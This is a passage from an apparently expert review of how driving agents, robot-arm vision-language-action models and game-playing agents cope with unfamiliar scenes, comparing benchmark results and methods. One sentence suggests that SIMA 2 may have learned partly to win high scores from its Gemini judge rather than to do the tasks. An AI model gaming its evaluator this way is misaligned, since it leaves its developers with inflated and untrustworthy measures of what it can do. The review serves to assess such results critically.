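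SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% of runs to 33% when the signs were altered, partly because of how CARLA scores stops. The agent still stopped for the signs, but too far short of the line, which CARLA penalises.

The systems were best at driving past objects that did not matter, though PlanT 2.0 was the main exception. When a construction site stood outside its lane, PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were directly ahead. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line, apparently because CARLA's construction sites have cones in a similar place. SimLingo slowed down beside construction sites outside its lane and prepared to change lanes, but usually drove on. Both systems drove about 10% slower on the changed routes in this category, which success rates don't measure.

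### A planner that needs no camera

PlanT 2.0's results show that accurate information about objects is not enough. Its combined score fell by a quarter, to below that of TF++, which has to find objects with its sensors. Unfamiliar roads probably did not cause the drop, because almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town 13.

In an earlier study, *PlanT 2.0*, the same researchers (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) edited the planner's list of objects to see how its planned path changed. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the path still swerved. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the car's lane, it did not swerve. The planner had learned to respond to cones, which in training always stood beside a blocked lane, rather than to the blocked space itself.

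PlanT 2.0 shows shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a cue that predicts the right action in its training data but need not predict it elsewhere. The planner learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that pulls out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. In the training data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore nearly always had a clear road. When Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the planner's car by 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was approaching, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. Neither bad vision nor strange objects can explain the mistake, because the oncoming cars were familiar objects and the planner was given their true positions.

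PlanT 2.0 had also learned one standard way of changing lanes. When the researchers moved the car closer to an obstacle, the planner did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. The expert it learned from, PDM-Lite, always made much the same manoeuvre, so the training data contained few sharper ones. SimLingo and TF++ also learned from PDM-Lite and may have picked up similar habits.

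PlanT 2.0's results can't be used to work out how much of a camera system's loss comes from vision. Its own input has no information about fences, and its road map has a resolution of only 50 cm. A barrier of hay bales may also enter its object list with dimensions unlike anything in its training data, so even accurate input can be unfamiliar. Its loss can't simply be subtracted from a camera system's either, because it lost more than TF++ and HiP-AD did. Those two clearly had trouble with vision as well, since they missed obstacles and animals. The safer conclusion is that better vision alone would not fix these systems.

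### Whether the tests are fair

The average loss of 53.6% in the new-behaviour category may partly reflect a lack of training examples, because a system trained by imitation can't copy behaviour it has never seen. In CARLA's standard training scenarios, a car can always get past an obstacle, and Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its own scenarios. Real roads also rarely end in a printed wall. These concerns don't apply to driving past a mailbox, which requires no new skill, and they apply much less to routes where the car must steer around something. The systems had practised that manoeuvre, yet they lost 34% on average when the obstacle changed.

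Some of the systems can also stop when familiar objects block the road. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) had systems drive between two parked cars and narrowed the gap in steps. When the gap was too narrow to pass safely, TF++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. Neither managed to wait at Fail2Drive's walls. These two systems seem to fail there at least partly because they don't treat an unfamiliar object as a reason to stop.

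The rule-based expert succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are drivable. But Gerstenecker and colleagues extended this expert, PDM-Lite, specifically to handle the new scenarios, so its small loss of 1.7 points doesn't measure how well hand-written rules generalise. The original PDM-Lite would be a fairer comparison with the learned systems, which had no such preparation. The expert also reads the simulator's internal data, so a driver with only a camera might not do as well.

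An expert can also fail in a scenario that is solvable. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine partly in the lane and confirmed by measurement that there was always room to pass, but the same extended expert hit the machine in every run. Anyone using the expert to check whether new scenarios were solvable would have wrongly classed these as impossible.

A car can also score higher by making the wrong decision. At widths too narrow to pass safely, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while TF++ stopped every time and averaged 40.6. SimLingo scored higher because it gained more points for progress than it lost in penalties. Fail2Drive limits this problem by removing its blockages after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can finish, and by counting any run with a collision as unsuccessful.

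Bulat and colleagues reward the right decision directly by averaging two rates, how often the car passes cleanly where there is room and how often it stops where there is not. A car that always stops scores 0.5. Across their driving tests, the expert scored 0.74 and the best learned system, TFv6, scored 0.60.

### Later systems on the same routes

Newer systems drive better on both kinds of route, but a large gap remains. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, list these results:

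| System | Input | Success, matched routes | Success, changed routes | Loss in points | Relative change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | Cameras | 75.7% | 62.7% | 13.0 | −12.9% |
| BevAD | Cameras | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 | −12.2% |
| BLUE | One camera | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 | −22.7% |
| TFv6 | Camera and lidar | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6 | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | Camera and lidar | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | −16.0% |

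BridgeDrive has the highest success rate on the changed routes, but it fails five times as often there as on the matched ones. In Bulat and colleagues' tests, it also hit the parked cars in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow to pass safely. A system can evidently score well on Fail2Drive without being able to judge whether it will fit through a gap.

BLUE is SimLingo with a small added network that decides, for each camera frame, whether the model should write a description before it acts. Ling and colleagues found that writing a description first improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a standard CARLA benchmark, and made it worse on 23.6%. They then ran SimLingo on about 400 training routes, with and without descriptions. They used these runs to train the added network to recognise when writing helps, and kept the rest of SimLingo frozen.

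BLUE has a higher success rate than SimLingo but does not generalise noticeably better. It leads by 4.7 points on the matched routes and 4.0 points on the changed ones, so its drop between the two is slightly larger, at 25.0 points compared with 24.3 for SimLingo. With 300 runs per system, the 4-point lead on the changed routes has a rough 95% interval of −4 to 12 points. BLUE slightly outperforms BevAD on the matched routes but trails it by almost 10 points on the changed ones.

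Another approach leaves the driving model unchanged and checks its plans before the car follows them. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that detects objects separately and uses fixed rules to reject unsafe paths. If the model offers no safe path, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as braking, passing or reversing, and the system checks that against the rules too. Adding it improved three driving models on both halves of Fail2Drive, mostly by preventing collisions. Their driving scores rose more on the changed routes.

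The system's gains also fit the view that these driving models have trouble with both vision and behaviour. The extra object detection helped mainly with pedestrians and animals that the driving models had missed, while the alternative manoeuvres helped most on routes that require new behaviour. The system includes additional trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the gains do not come from the rules alone. Sometimes the system found no safe manoeuvre and stopped, which prevented a collision but did not complete the route.

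## Robot arms under new lighting and backgrounds

Training a simulated robot arm to ignore changes to the table can also improve its performance under new lighting. In one pick-and-place task, such training raised a policy's success rate under unseen lighting from 29% to 52%, although the lighting never changed during training. The policy still failed almost half the time. Across a wider range of policies, moving the camera or starting the arm in an unusual position usually hurts performance more than new lighting or a new background.

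### Varying the table, then changing the light

The pick-and-place result comes from *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses two vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA generates each action piece by piece, as a language model generates text. π0.5 starts from random numbers and refines them into a short series of movements.

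The robot has to put a named object on a plate while another object lies on the table as a distraction. Peng and colleagues first trained both models to imitate about 16,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the RL algorithm PPO. During the PPO stage, they varied the positions of the objects and used 16 types of object and 16 table surfaces, but kept the lighting fixed. The tests used 20 new lighting conditions, five new surfaces, target objects outside the training area, and clutter of two to eight objects, half of them of unseen types.

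PPO rewards the robot for grasping and placing the object, but this reward doesn't directly indicate which changes in the image matter. Peng and colleagues' method, PAIR-VLA, adds that information through two altered copies of each camera image. One copy keeps the pixels that show the robot, the target and the plate, and replaces the rest with an empty table from another scene, so the right action stays the same. For the other copy, the simulator shifts or turns the target and renders the scene again, which usually changes the right action.

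If π(o) is the model's probability distribution over actions for image o, the two extra losses are

L_background = KL(π(o) ‖ π(o_background))

L_moved = −min(c, KL(π(o) ‖ π(o_moved)))

KL measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Training minimises

L = L_PPO + α L_background + β L_moved

so it makes the actions more alike when only the background changes and more different when the target moves. The cap c stops the model from lowering its loss indefinitely by exaggerating the second difference. The finished policy needs neither copy.

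The success rates were:

| Unseen condition | OpenVLA, PPO | OpenVLA, both losses | π0.5, PPO | π0.5, background loss | π0.5, moved-object loss | π0.5, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table surface | 87.0% | 94.5% | 63.5% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 80.2% |
| Lighting | 72.1% | 80.5% | 28.5% | 44.6% | 33.5% | 51.7% |
| Target position | 83.6% | 90.6% | 56.5% | 67.9% | 53.3% | 69.4% |
| Clutter | 68.9% | 82.4% | 36.5% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 50.2% |

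The background loss alone raised π0.5's success under new lighting by 16 percentage points. This makes sense because new lighting also changes the table's colour and brightness. The pasted tables come from scenes with every object hidden, so they probably lack the objects' shadows too. A policy that has learned to ignore shadows should be affected less when new lighting moves them.

Varied surfaces alone seem to help much less. The PPO policies were trained on the same 16 surfaces, yet π0.5 succeeded only 28.5% of the time under new lighting. Liu, Gao and others had earlier found that RL made VLA models no more robust to visual changes than imitation did, and suggested that neither protects against changes beyond those in training. Peng and colleagues did not train a policy on only one surface for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much the variety contributed.

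Some of the improvement may come from learning the task better. With both losses, OpenVLA reached 90% success in a familiar scene after 80 training steps, compared with about 240 for PPO. It also gained about as much under new lighting (8 points) as it did on new surfaces and with new target positions. For π0.5, the gain under new lighting was the largest of the four, at 23 points, which is harder to explain as a general improvement.

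A separate camera test gives clearer evidence. Here the unchanged-action copy showed the same scene from another angle, and both methods trained with camera rotations of up to 20 degrees. Within that range, PPO and PAIR-VLA both succeeded about 70% of the time. At 28 degrees, PAIR-VLA succeeded 33% of the time and PPO 21%, so the extra losses helped only beyond the training range. But this test measures extrapolation along one factor, whereas the lighting test measures transfer between factors.

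The study covers one task in one simulator, which supplied exact outlines of the objects. It also includes no policy trained with randomised lighting, so it does not show how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

### Which changes cost the most

An earlier benchmark, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), tested five robot systems on 20 simulated tasks while changing 14 factors. Four of them had learned from 100 unaltered demonstrations per task. Individual changes lowered success by 30 to 50% in relative terms, and all the changes together lowered it by at least 75%. Extra objects, a new colour for the target object and new lighting did the most damage. The lighting test was harsh because it set the three main lights to random colours between black and half brightness.

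Moving the camera worsened the performance of two policies that act directly on camera images but had little effect on two that first use depth to rebuild the scene in 3D. Rebuilding the scene did not protect against changes in colour, because the 3D version keeps the colours of the original images.

Pumacay and colleagues also tested how much of the loss could be avoided by training under the changes. With all the changes at once, the success rate of a 3D policy called PerAct fell from about 34.5% to 6.4%. Training it under all the changes raised this to 27.5%, recovering three quarters of the loss. They conclude that the changes also make the tasks harder, but the remaining loss may instead be because 100 demonstrations per task are too few to cover so much variety.

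The ranking was different for VLA models. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed seven factors separately. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models lost:

| Model | Original success | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
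| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 75.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.4 | 59.9 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 78.5 | 51.6 | 27.1 | 2.8 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.4 | 87.6 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 19.1 | 60.7 | 12.5 | 17.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 78.8 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 62.1 | 60.1 | 29.6 | 23.1 |

Moving the camera reduced performance most on average, closely followed by changing the arm's starting pose. Changing the lighting reduced it about half as much, and changing the background least. This ranking partly reflects the size of the changes. Fei and colleagues moved the camera by up to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, though they call their changes modest. Moving the camera, unlike changing the lighting, also shifts where objects appear in the image, so the policy has to relate image to movement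 in a new way.

Newer models have reduced some of these losses. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of tests with a new starting pose, 94.1% with a new background and 86.8% with new lighting, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses 1.6 points under new lighting and 78.8 points when the camera moves. In the same comparison, π0.5 loses 0.8 points under new lighting. The difference between 0.8 and 1.6 means little because, as *DIVA* (2026) notes, the benchmark runs each of its 1,142 lighting variants once, which leaves a margin of error of about 2 points around a score near 90%.

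Training on varied scenes helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations that varied in the same ways as the tests. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Its scores under new lighting and backgrounds were already above 90% and rose by 2 to 3 points. Since the training covered every factor in the test, these gains are not evidence that varying one factor in training improves performance when a different factor changes.

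Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with two changes at once. It consistently did worse than its single-change results would predict under the multiplication rule used earlier for the simulated houses.

### How much a wrist camera helps

Fei and colleagues attribute much of the models' robustness to new lighting to cameras on the robot's wrist, which see the object from close up. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time when only the main camera was blacked out. In the table, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 27.1 points under new lighting and the version with one lost 11.3, which is consistent with this explanation.

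OpenVLA-OFT lost only 2.8 points under new backgrounds even without a wrist camera, so the camera cannot explain why new backgrounds have such a small effect. Part of the reason may be that policies memorise the target's position and reach for it whatever the background. Several models coped well when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects but failed much more often when the target was moved.

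π0.5 lost less than a point under new lighting in LIBERO-Plus but succeeded only 28.5% of the time in Peng and colleagues' lighting test. A wrist camera might also help explain the difference, since the robot in Peng and colleagues' test had only one camera, which viewed the table from outside. The two tests also used different lighting, tasks and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Wrist cameras did not prevent large drops in performance on a real robot. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, used a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. Their encoder, CAIP, was trained on about 32,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, plus 88 hours of robot recordings. It learned to match each image with the hand movements of roughly the next two seconds. The researchers then froze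 the encoder and trained a policy on 200 demonstrations per task, all in normal light.

They compared CAIP with two other frozen encoders: MVP, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and the image encoder of the vision-language model Qwen3.5. The tasks were turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts. The average success rates were:

| Encoder | Normal light | Extra lamp | Dimmed light |
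|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| CAIP | 81.3% | 51.4% | 43.1% |

CAIP scored highest in every condition, mainly because its score under normal conditions was much higher. It kept 63% of its normal success under the extra lamp and 53% in dimmed light, while Qwen3.5 kept 62% and 67%. In dimmed light, CAIP lost 38 points and MVP lost 35. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen3.5 sometimes keeps a larger share of its success, but they base their claim of robustness on absolute scores.

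The loss also depended on the task. Under the extra lamp, CAIP fell from 75% to 25% at turning on a lamp but only from 100% to 94% at dispensing soap. Each figure comes from 12 trials, so the results for single tasks are rough. (A score of 93.75% is impossible with 12 trials that either pass or fail, so the scoring probably gives credit for partial success.)

### Choosing which parts of the image to use

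A policy can also become more robust without any variation in training if it learns to use only the relevant parts of the image. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Attentive Feature Aggregation* with 14 frozen encoders and ten simulated tasks. They trained each policy on 25 demonstrations per task under fixed conditions, then tested it after either randomising the brightness, colour, position and direction of the lights or changing the tabletop to one of 30 textures.

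An encoder's usual summary of the whole image includes the irrelevant tabletop. Tsagkas and colleagues replaced the summary with a small trainable layer. The layer compares a learned list of numbers, the query q, with the description of each image patch:

output = softmax(q · (F W_K)ᵀ / √d) F W_V

F contains the patch descriptions, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights. If the gripper and the object fill 10 of 196 patches, a plain average gives them 5% of the weight. If their match scores are 5 higher than those of the other patches, their share rises to 10e⁵/(10e⁵ + 186), or 89%, so a new tabletop has much less effect on the output.

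In the training conditions, the layer raised average success only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.4%. In the altered scenes, it gave the best results of four methods for 11 of the 14 encoders and tripled the success rate for some. The exceptions were CLIP, R3M and a network trained to classify photographs. Tsagkas and colleagues think CLIP and the classifier benefit less because their training emphasised the image as a whole. These results combine lighting and tabletop changes, so they do not show how much the layer helps with lighting alone.

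The layer also helped two real robots. When one robot had to put a small box in a tin, unfamiliar objects on the table cut the ordinary policy's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%. With the new layer, the rate fell only from 85% to 75%. In a pushing task with new objects and lighting, the ordinary policy failed every time and the policy with the new layer succeeded every time. However, the two policies made only 16 attempts in total under those conditions.

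### Why steady outputs can go with failed tasks

Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboChallenge* that background changes hardly matter for VLA models. Their service lets researchers test models on ten real robots over the internet. The team cannot keep the lighting and cameras exactly the same from day to day, and it expects models to handle the remaining variation. In what they call a proof of concept, they took one input from a typical run, altered or partly covered the images, and found that the models' planned movements stayed much the same. They also say that background changes have not affected their test results much, but they give no success rates for altered backgrounds.

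Closed-loop tests often find substantial losses. π0, which Yakefu and colleagues also tested, lost 15.7 points under new backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained VLA models by letting them practise inside a learned video simulator. Altering the LIBERO scenes reduced success by an average of 30.2% in relative terms for models that practised in a simulator trained to predict pixels accurately, and by 18.6% for models whose simulator was trained to make the practice useful.

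Both observations can be true because small changes in output can add up over a task. Suppose a new background shifts every movement by 0.2 mm in the same direction, too little to notice on a graph of the planned path. Over 80 steps, the length of a practice attempt in Peng and colleagues' study, an uncorrected gripper would end up 16 mm off course, which could be enough to miss a handle. But a policy that watches the gripper may correct such errors, so we can't tell from the change in output alone whether the arm will succeed.

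The choice of input also matters. Many slightly different movements work while the arm is in open space, but closing the gripper around an object allows much less error. A single image from a typical run may not come from the moment when a small change would cause a failure.

Steady outputs can also mean that a policy is ignoring the image. When Fei and colleagues changed both the goal and the written instruction, the models still tended to carry out the original task. Such a model would look very stable against a new background. A fairer test of outputs would follow Peng and colleagues' method and also move the target object, to check that the planned movement changes in response.

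The disagreement about backgrounds is smaller than it appears. Several strong models lost fewer than 10 points to new backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus, so Yakefu and colleagues may be right about some of them. Their robots' demonstrations may also include some natural variation in lighting, which standard LIBERO training lacks. But Yakefu and colleagues' evidence does not extend to lighting in general, since Sharma and colleagues' best policy lost 30 to 38 points under new lighting on a real robot.

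Success rates from closed-loop tests are better evidence of whether a robot will complete its task. Yakefu and colleagues already have most of what such a test needs. Before each attempt, their staff match the objects' positions to a reference photograph overlaid on the live camera view. Repeating the same starting positions with a new tablecloth or a dimmed lamp would show directly how much each change lowers the success rate.

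## Random mazes and unseen video games

Agents trained in a few hundred random mazes do almost as well in new mazes from the same generator. A new visual style can reduce performance far more. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game about climbing a tower, one agent reached about floor 6 in unfamiliar towers but only about floor 1 when the visual style was also unfamiliar. Recent agents can complete some tasks in commercial games they never trained on, but a new game changes so much at once that these results are weak evidence of how well agents handle new weather or lighting.

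### Training in ten mazes or a thousand

A short program can generate thousands of mazes, which made them an early test of whether agents trained from pixels could handle new maps. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained RL agents in 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 random mazes and tested them in 100 others. Average reward in the new mazes rose as the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then stayed flat. They suggest that 100 mazes offer enough variety for agents to learn a general way of exploring.

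In *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019), Beeching, Wolf and colleagues found a similar limit in ViZDoom, the simulator that runs Doom. When their agents trained in 16 or 64 mazes, their scores in 64 held-out mazes rose at first, then fell as the agents overfitted to the training mazes. With either 256 or 1,024 training mazes, scores levelled off at the same value. In Procgen, however, Cobbe and others found in 2019 that agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game and sometimes needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

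Beeching and colleagues then trained agents on several tasks, using 256 mazes for training and 64 for testing. In one task the agent has to find the exit. In another it has to find an object and return to where it started. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Maze size | Find the exit, training mazes | Find the exit, new mazes | Find and return, training mazes | Find and return, new mazes |
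|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
| 11 × 11 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 70.9% | 64.0% |
| 13 × 13 | 84.1% | 79.8% | 57.7% | 52.9% |

The generalisation gap never exceeds 7 percentage points. With 64 mazes, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these gaps could individually be due to chance. But the agents did worse in the new mazes in all eight comparisons, which suggests a small but real loss in performance.

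Maze size affected success much more than whether the agents had seen the maze before. Even in mazes the agents had trained in, success at finding and returning was 41 points lower in the largest mazes than in the smallest. Some of that gap may be due to short training, because Beeching and colleagues stopped before agents on the harder versions had finished improving.

In another task, the agent had to collect eight objects in a fixed order. It scored almost the same in training mazes (0.084) and new ones (0.083), but only because it hardly learned the task. A perfect score is about 1.

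### Whether agents remember a new maze

An agent can find the goal in a new maze without learning anything about the maze's layout. Dhiman and colleagues designed a test of whether an agent has learned the layout. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it starts again in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. An agent that remembers the way should get there faster on later trips.

Let t₁ be the step at which the agent first reaches the goal, t_N the step of its last visit and N the number of visits. The test compares the first search with the average later trip:

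ratio = t₁ / [(t_N − t₁)/(N − 1)]

If an agent first finds the goal at step 300 and returns at steps 400, 500 and 600, its later trips average 100 steps and the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 means the first visit did not help.

When an agent was trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal moved between episodes, the average ratio was above 1, although the agent did not take the shortest routes. After training in 1,000 mazes, agents showed no measurable sign of using what they had learned about an unseen maze. In a simple square loop with two routes to the goal, an agent took the shorter one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

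Dhiman and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer a skill to unseen maps. However, the ratio was also close to 1 in ten of the mazes the agent had trained in, so it seems never to have learned to use its memory while the maze kept changing, which is a training failure rather than a generalisation gap.

Beeching and colleagues' find-and-return task does not settle whether a different agent would remember, because an agent could often get back to the start by wandering. The task allows 2,100 steps, and the maze generator removes 40% of the walls at random, which opens extra routes. Comparing the time taken to return with the time taken to find the object would be more informative.

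Agents cope better with new mazes when they are given a map. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that receives a black-and-white map of each maze along with its own view. The agent trained in 100 mazes of up to 13 × 13 cells and found more than 90% of its targets in larger test mazes of up to 21 × 21 cells. The two studies used different agents, but together they suggest that early agents found it harder to remember a new layout than to follow a route through it.

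### New floors and a new visual theme

Most maze experiments keep the same visual style in training and testing. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) was an attempt to test layout and appearance separately. For each floor, its program first sets the order of events, such as finding a key before unlocking a door. It then arranges rooms on a grid to suit that order and fills each room from a template. A separate setting gives the floor one of five themes, such as Ancient or Industrial, which determines its textures and the shapes of its objects.

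Juliani and colleagues recommend training in 100 towers and testing in five others. The easier test uses themes from training, and the harder one uses a theme the agent has never seen.

Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, ran both tests on an agent trained by PPO in the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes. To save time, they limited each tower to ten floors. The average floor reached was:

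| Towers | Themes | Average floor |
|---|---|---|
| Training towers | Familiar | 8.66 |
| New towers | Familiar | about 6 |
| New towers | Unfamiliar | 1.15 and 0.93 |

New layouts reduced the agent's progress by about 2.7 floors, and new themes reduced it by another 5. The floors differ in difficulty, though. The first five have no special puzzles, and locked doors with keys first appear on floor 5, where most runs in familiar themes ended. In an unfamiliar theme, the agent usually failed before reaching any puzzle.

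Appearance affected the agent's performance even in the themes it had trained in. Averaging over those themes hides the differences between them. For example, one puzzle requires two precise jumps in a row to reach a key. The agent solved it 33% of the time in the Modern theme, 30% in Industrial and never in Ancient.

A better agent's performance might drop less. This one trained from scratch on only three themes, and its network had no memory beyond the last three frames. Pleines and colleagues also mistakenly divided the pixel values by 255 twice, which made the network's inputs very small. This may have made learning harder, but it can't explain the drop by itself because the error applied in every theme.

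Training with varied appearances can make an agent robust to visual changes if the range is wide enough. Dhiman and colleagues put random textures on the walls of their training mazes, and their agents did about as well in new mazes with those textures as without them. Training on three themes was evidently not enough in Obstacle Tower, where the shapes of objects also change.

Human players reach about floor 15 on average. The winning agent in a 2019 competition averaged 19.4 after learning partly from human demonstrations. But the competition tested agents only in the Ancient and Moorish themes, so the winning score does not show how that agent would handle an unfamiliar style. The score also can't be compared directly with Pleines and colleagues' results, because their towers stopped at floor 10.

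### Giving the agent depth and labels

If an agent fails in new places because it misreads the images, it should do better when it receives a clearer description of the scene. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, tested this with city driving and off-road biking in the game Grand Theft Auto V, and with battles in ViZDoom. Some agents received only the camera image. Others also received several kinds of information about each pixel:

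- its distance from the camera and the direction its surface faces;
- the kind of object it belongs to, and where that object ends;
- its movement since the previous frame;
- in Grand Theft Auto V, the colour of the surface without the effect of light.

The driving and biking agents learned by imitating about 3.5 hours of recordings of the game's autopilot on 100 routes. They then attempted 40 routes in unvisited parts of the map. Giving them all the extra information directly from the game roughly doubled the success rate on both tasks. In ViZDoom, where the test used new labyrinths, the number of enemies killed rose by more than 20%.

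A real camera does not provide perfect labels, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to predict this information from the images. Agents that used the predictions still did significantly better than agents with images alone. A third kind of agent had the same network but never received the correct labels during training, and it needed about ten times as much driving data to match the agents that used predictions. This suggests that the labels themselves helped, not just the larger network.

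The improvement was mainly in generalisation. For one comparison, Zhou and colleagues moved some test routes into the training set. All the agents, including those that used only images, then succeeded on those routes between 94% and 100% of the time. The image-only agents could therefore learn the routes, but they could not drive well in places where they had not practised.

Depth and object labels helped most. Surface colour without lighting removes shadows and glare but seemed to add little, possibly because the agents had already trained at different times of day and in different weather. Zhou and colleagues also varied both during testing, but they averaged the results, so the experiment does not show how much either mattered.

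### Agents that play commercial games

Newer agents begin with far more knowledge than the maze agents had. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The agent sees the screen, receives a written instruction and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of human players and then by RL, in seven commercial games (including Valheim and No Man's Sky) and three research environments.

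In new starting situations within its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players with the same time limits. Human raters scored some tasks and programs scored the rest.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on videos. They collected 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, all with an overlay showing the player's controller. A separate network read the button presses from the overlay. The team then hid the overlay and trained NitroGen to predict the player's actions from the game image.

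Both teams tested their agents on games held out of the gameplay training:

| Held-out game | Extra training in that game | Judge | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, a Viking survival game (SIMA 2) | None | Program that reads on-screen text | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | 32% on 25 tasks |
| Minecraft (SIMA 2) | None | The game's internal data | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | 19% on 16 tasks |
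| A 2D dungeon game (NitroGen) | Yes | People | Average relative gain of 10% over training from scratch | None |
| A 3D action role-playing game (NitroGen) | Yes | People | Average relative gain of 25% over training from scratch | None |

The human scores for ASKA and Minecraft come from people who had played other video games but never these two. The SIMA Team recorded their first attempts because players learned the basics within two or three tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of these newcomers.

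SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. A category may count even if the agent succeeded in only one of a task's 15 starting worlds, so this does not mean that it succeeded 52% of the time. The results are only roughly comparable with those of the human players, who attempted just a sample of the tasks. The humans tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

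SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of another set of tasks in ASKA, an unfamiliar game. The SIMA Team then let it practise in ASKA, with Gemini scoring each attempt, until its average score passed the threshold for success on every task. After this practice, the test was no longer zero-shot. Gemini also supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the agent may have learned partly how to get high scores from Gemini. There is some separate evidence of progress, since the practised agent got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour.

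Learning from other games gave the NitroGen agent a better start on a new game, but the tests did not measure whether it could play that game immediately, because it first trained on 30 hours of play from it. The paper's summary goes further and reports that the agent transfers well to unseen games, with a relative improvement of up to 52%. That figure is for combat tasks. The gain was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to the new game. A relative gain of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 50% to 76%.

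Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen without extra training on 30 tasks in ten games, but those games were not held out from its training data. They found no significant difference between games with fixed maps and games that generate new levels, which they take as evidence that the agent can adapt to new situations. With 15 attempts per game, the test could have detected only a large difference. The games also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the agent succeeded because it had memorised a map or because the game was easy.

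### What a new game changes

Replacing one game with another changes the appearance, map, controls and goals all at once. If an agent fails to light a campfire in ASKA, it may have failed to recognise the wood, find the right menu or understand the rules. Tests on unseen games cannot narrow down these causes, unlike the driving and house experiments that changed one factor at a time.

Success is also hard to interpret. Gemini's pretraining data may have included Minecraft footage and guides, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to test whether SIMA 2 could use such knowledge. ASKA is a stricter test because it first went on sale in June 2024 and there is less material about it, but Gemini's training data could still include some, depending on when Google collected it.

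Without training on gameplay, the small version of Gemini completed only 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and a more powerful version completed 7.0%. Background knowledge alone is therefore not enough, and SIMA 2 must have gained useful skills from its training games. But SIMA 1 had also trained on gameplay and used pretrained image encoders, and in ASKA it managed little beyond opening the map or picking up nearby objects. SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 may come from better vision, a better understanding of instructions or more knowledge about games.

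The SIMA Team also had SIMA 2 follow people's instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a darker-looking game with an unfamiliar suction tool. The agent also found its way to landmarks in realistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive scenes from text or images. The team gave no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the agent can sometimes cope with a new visual style but not how often.

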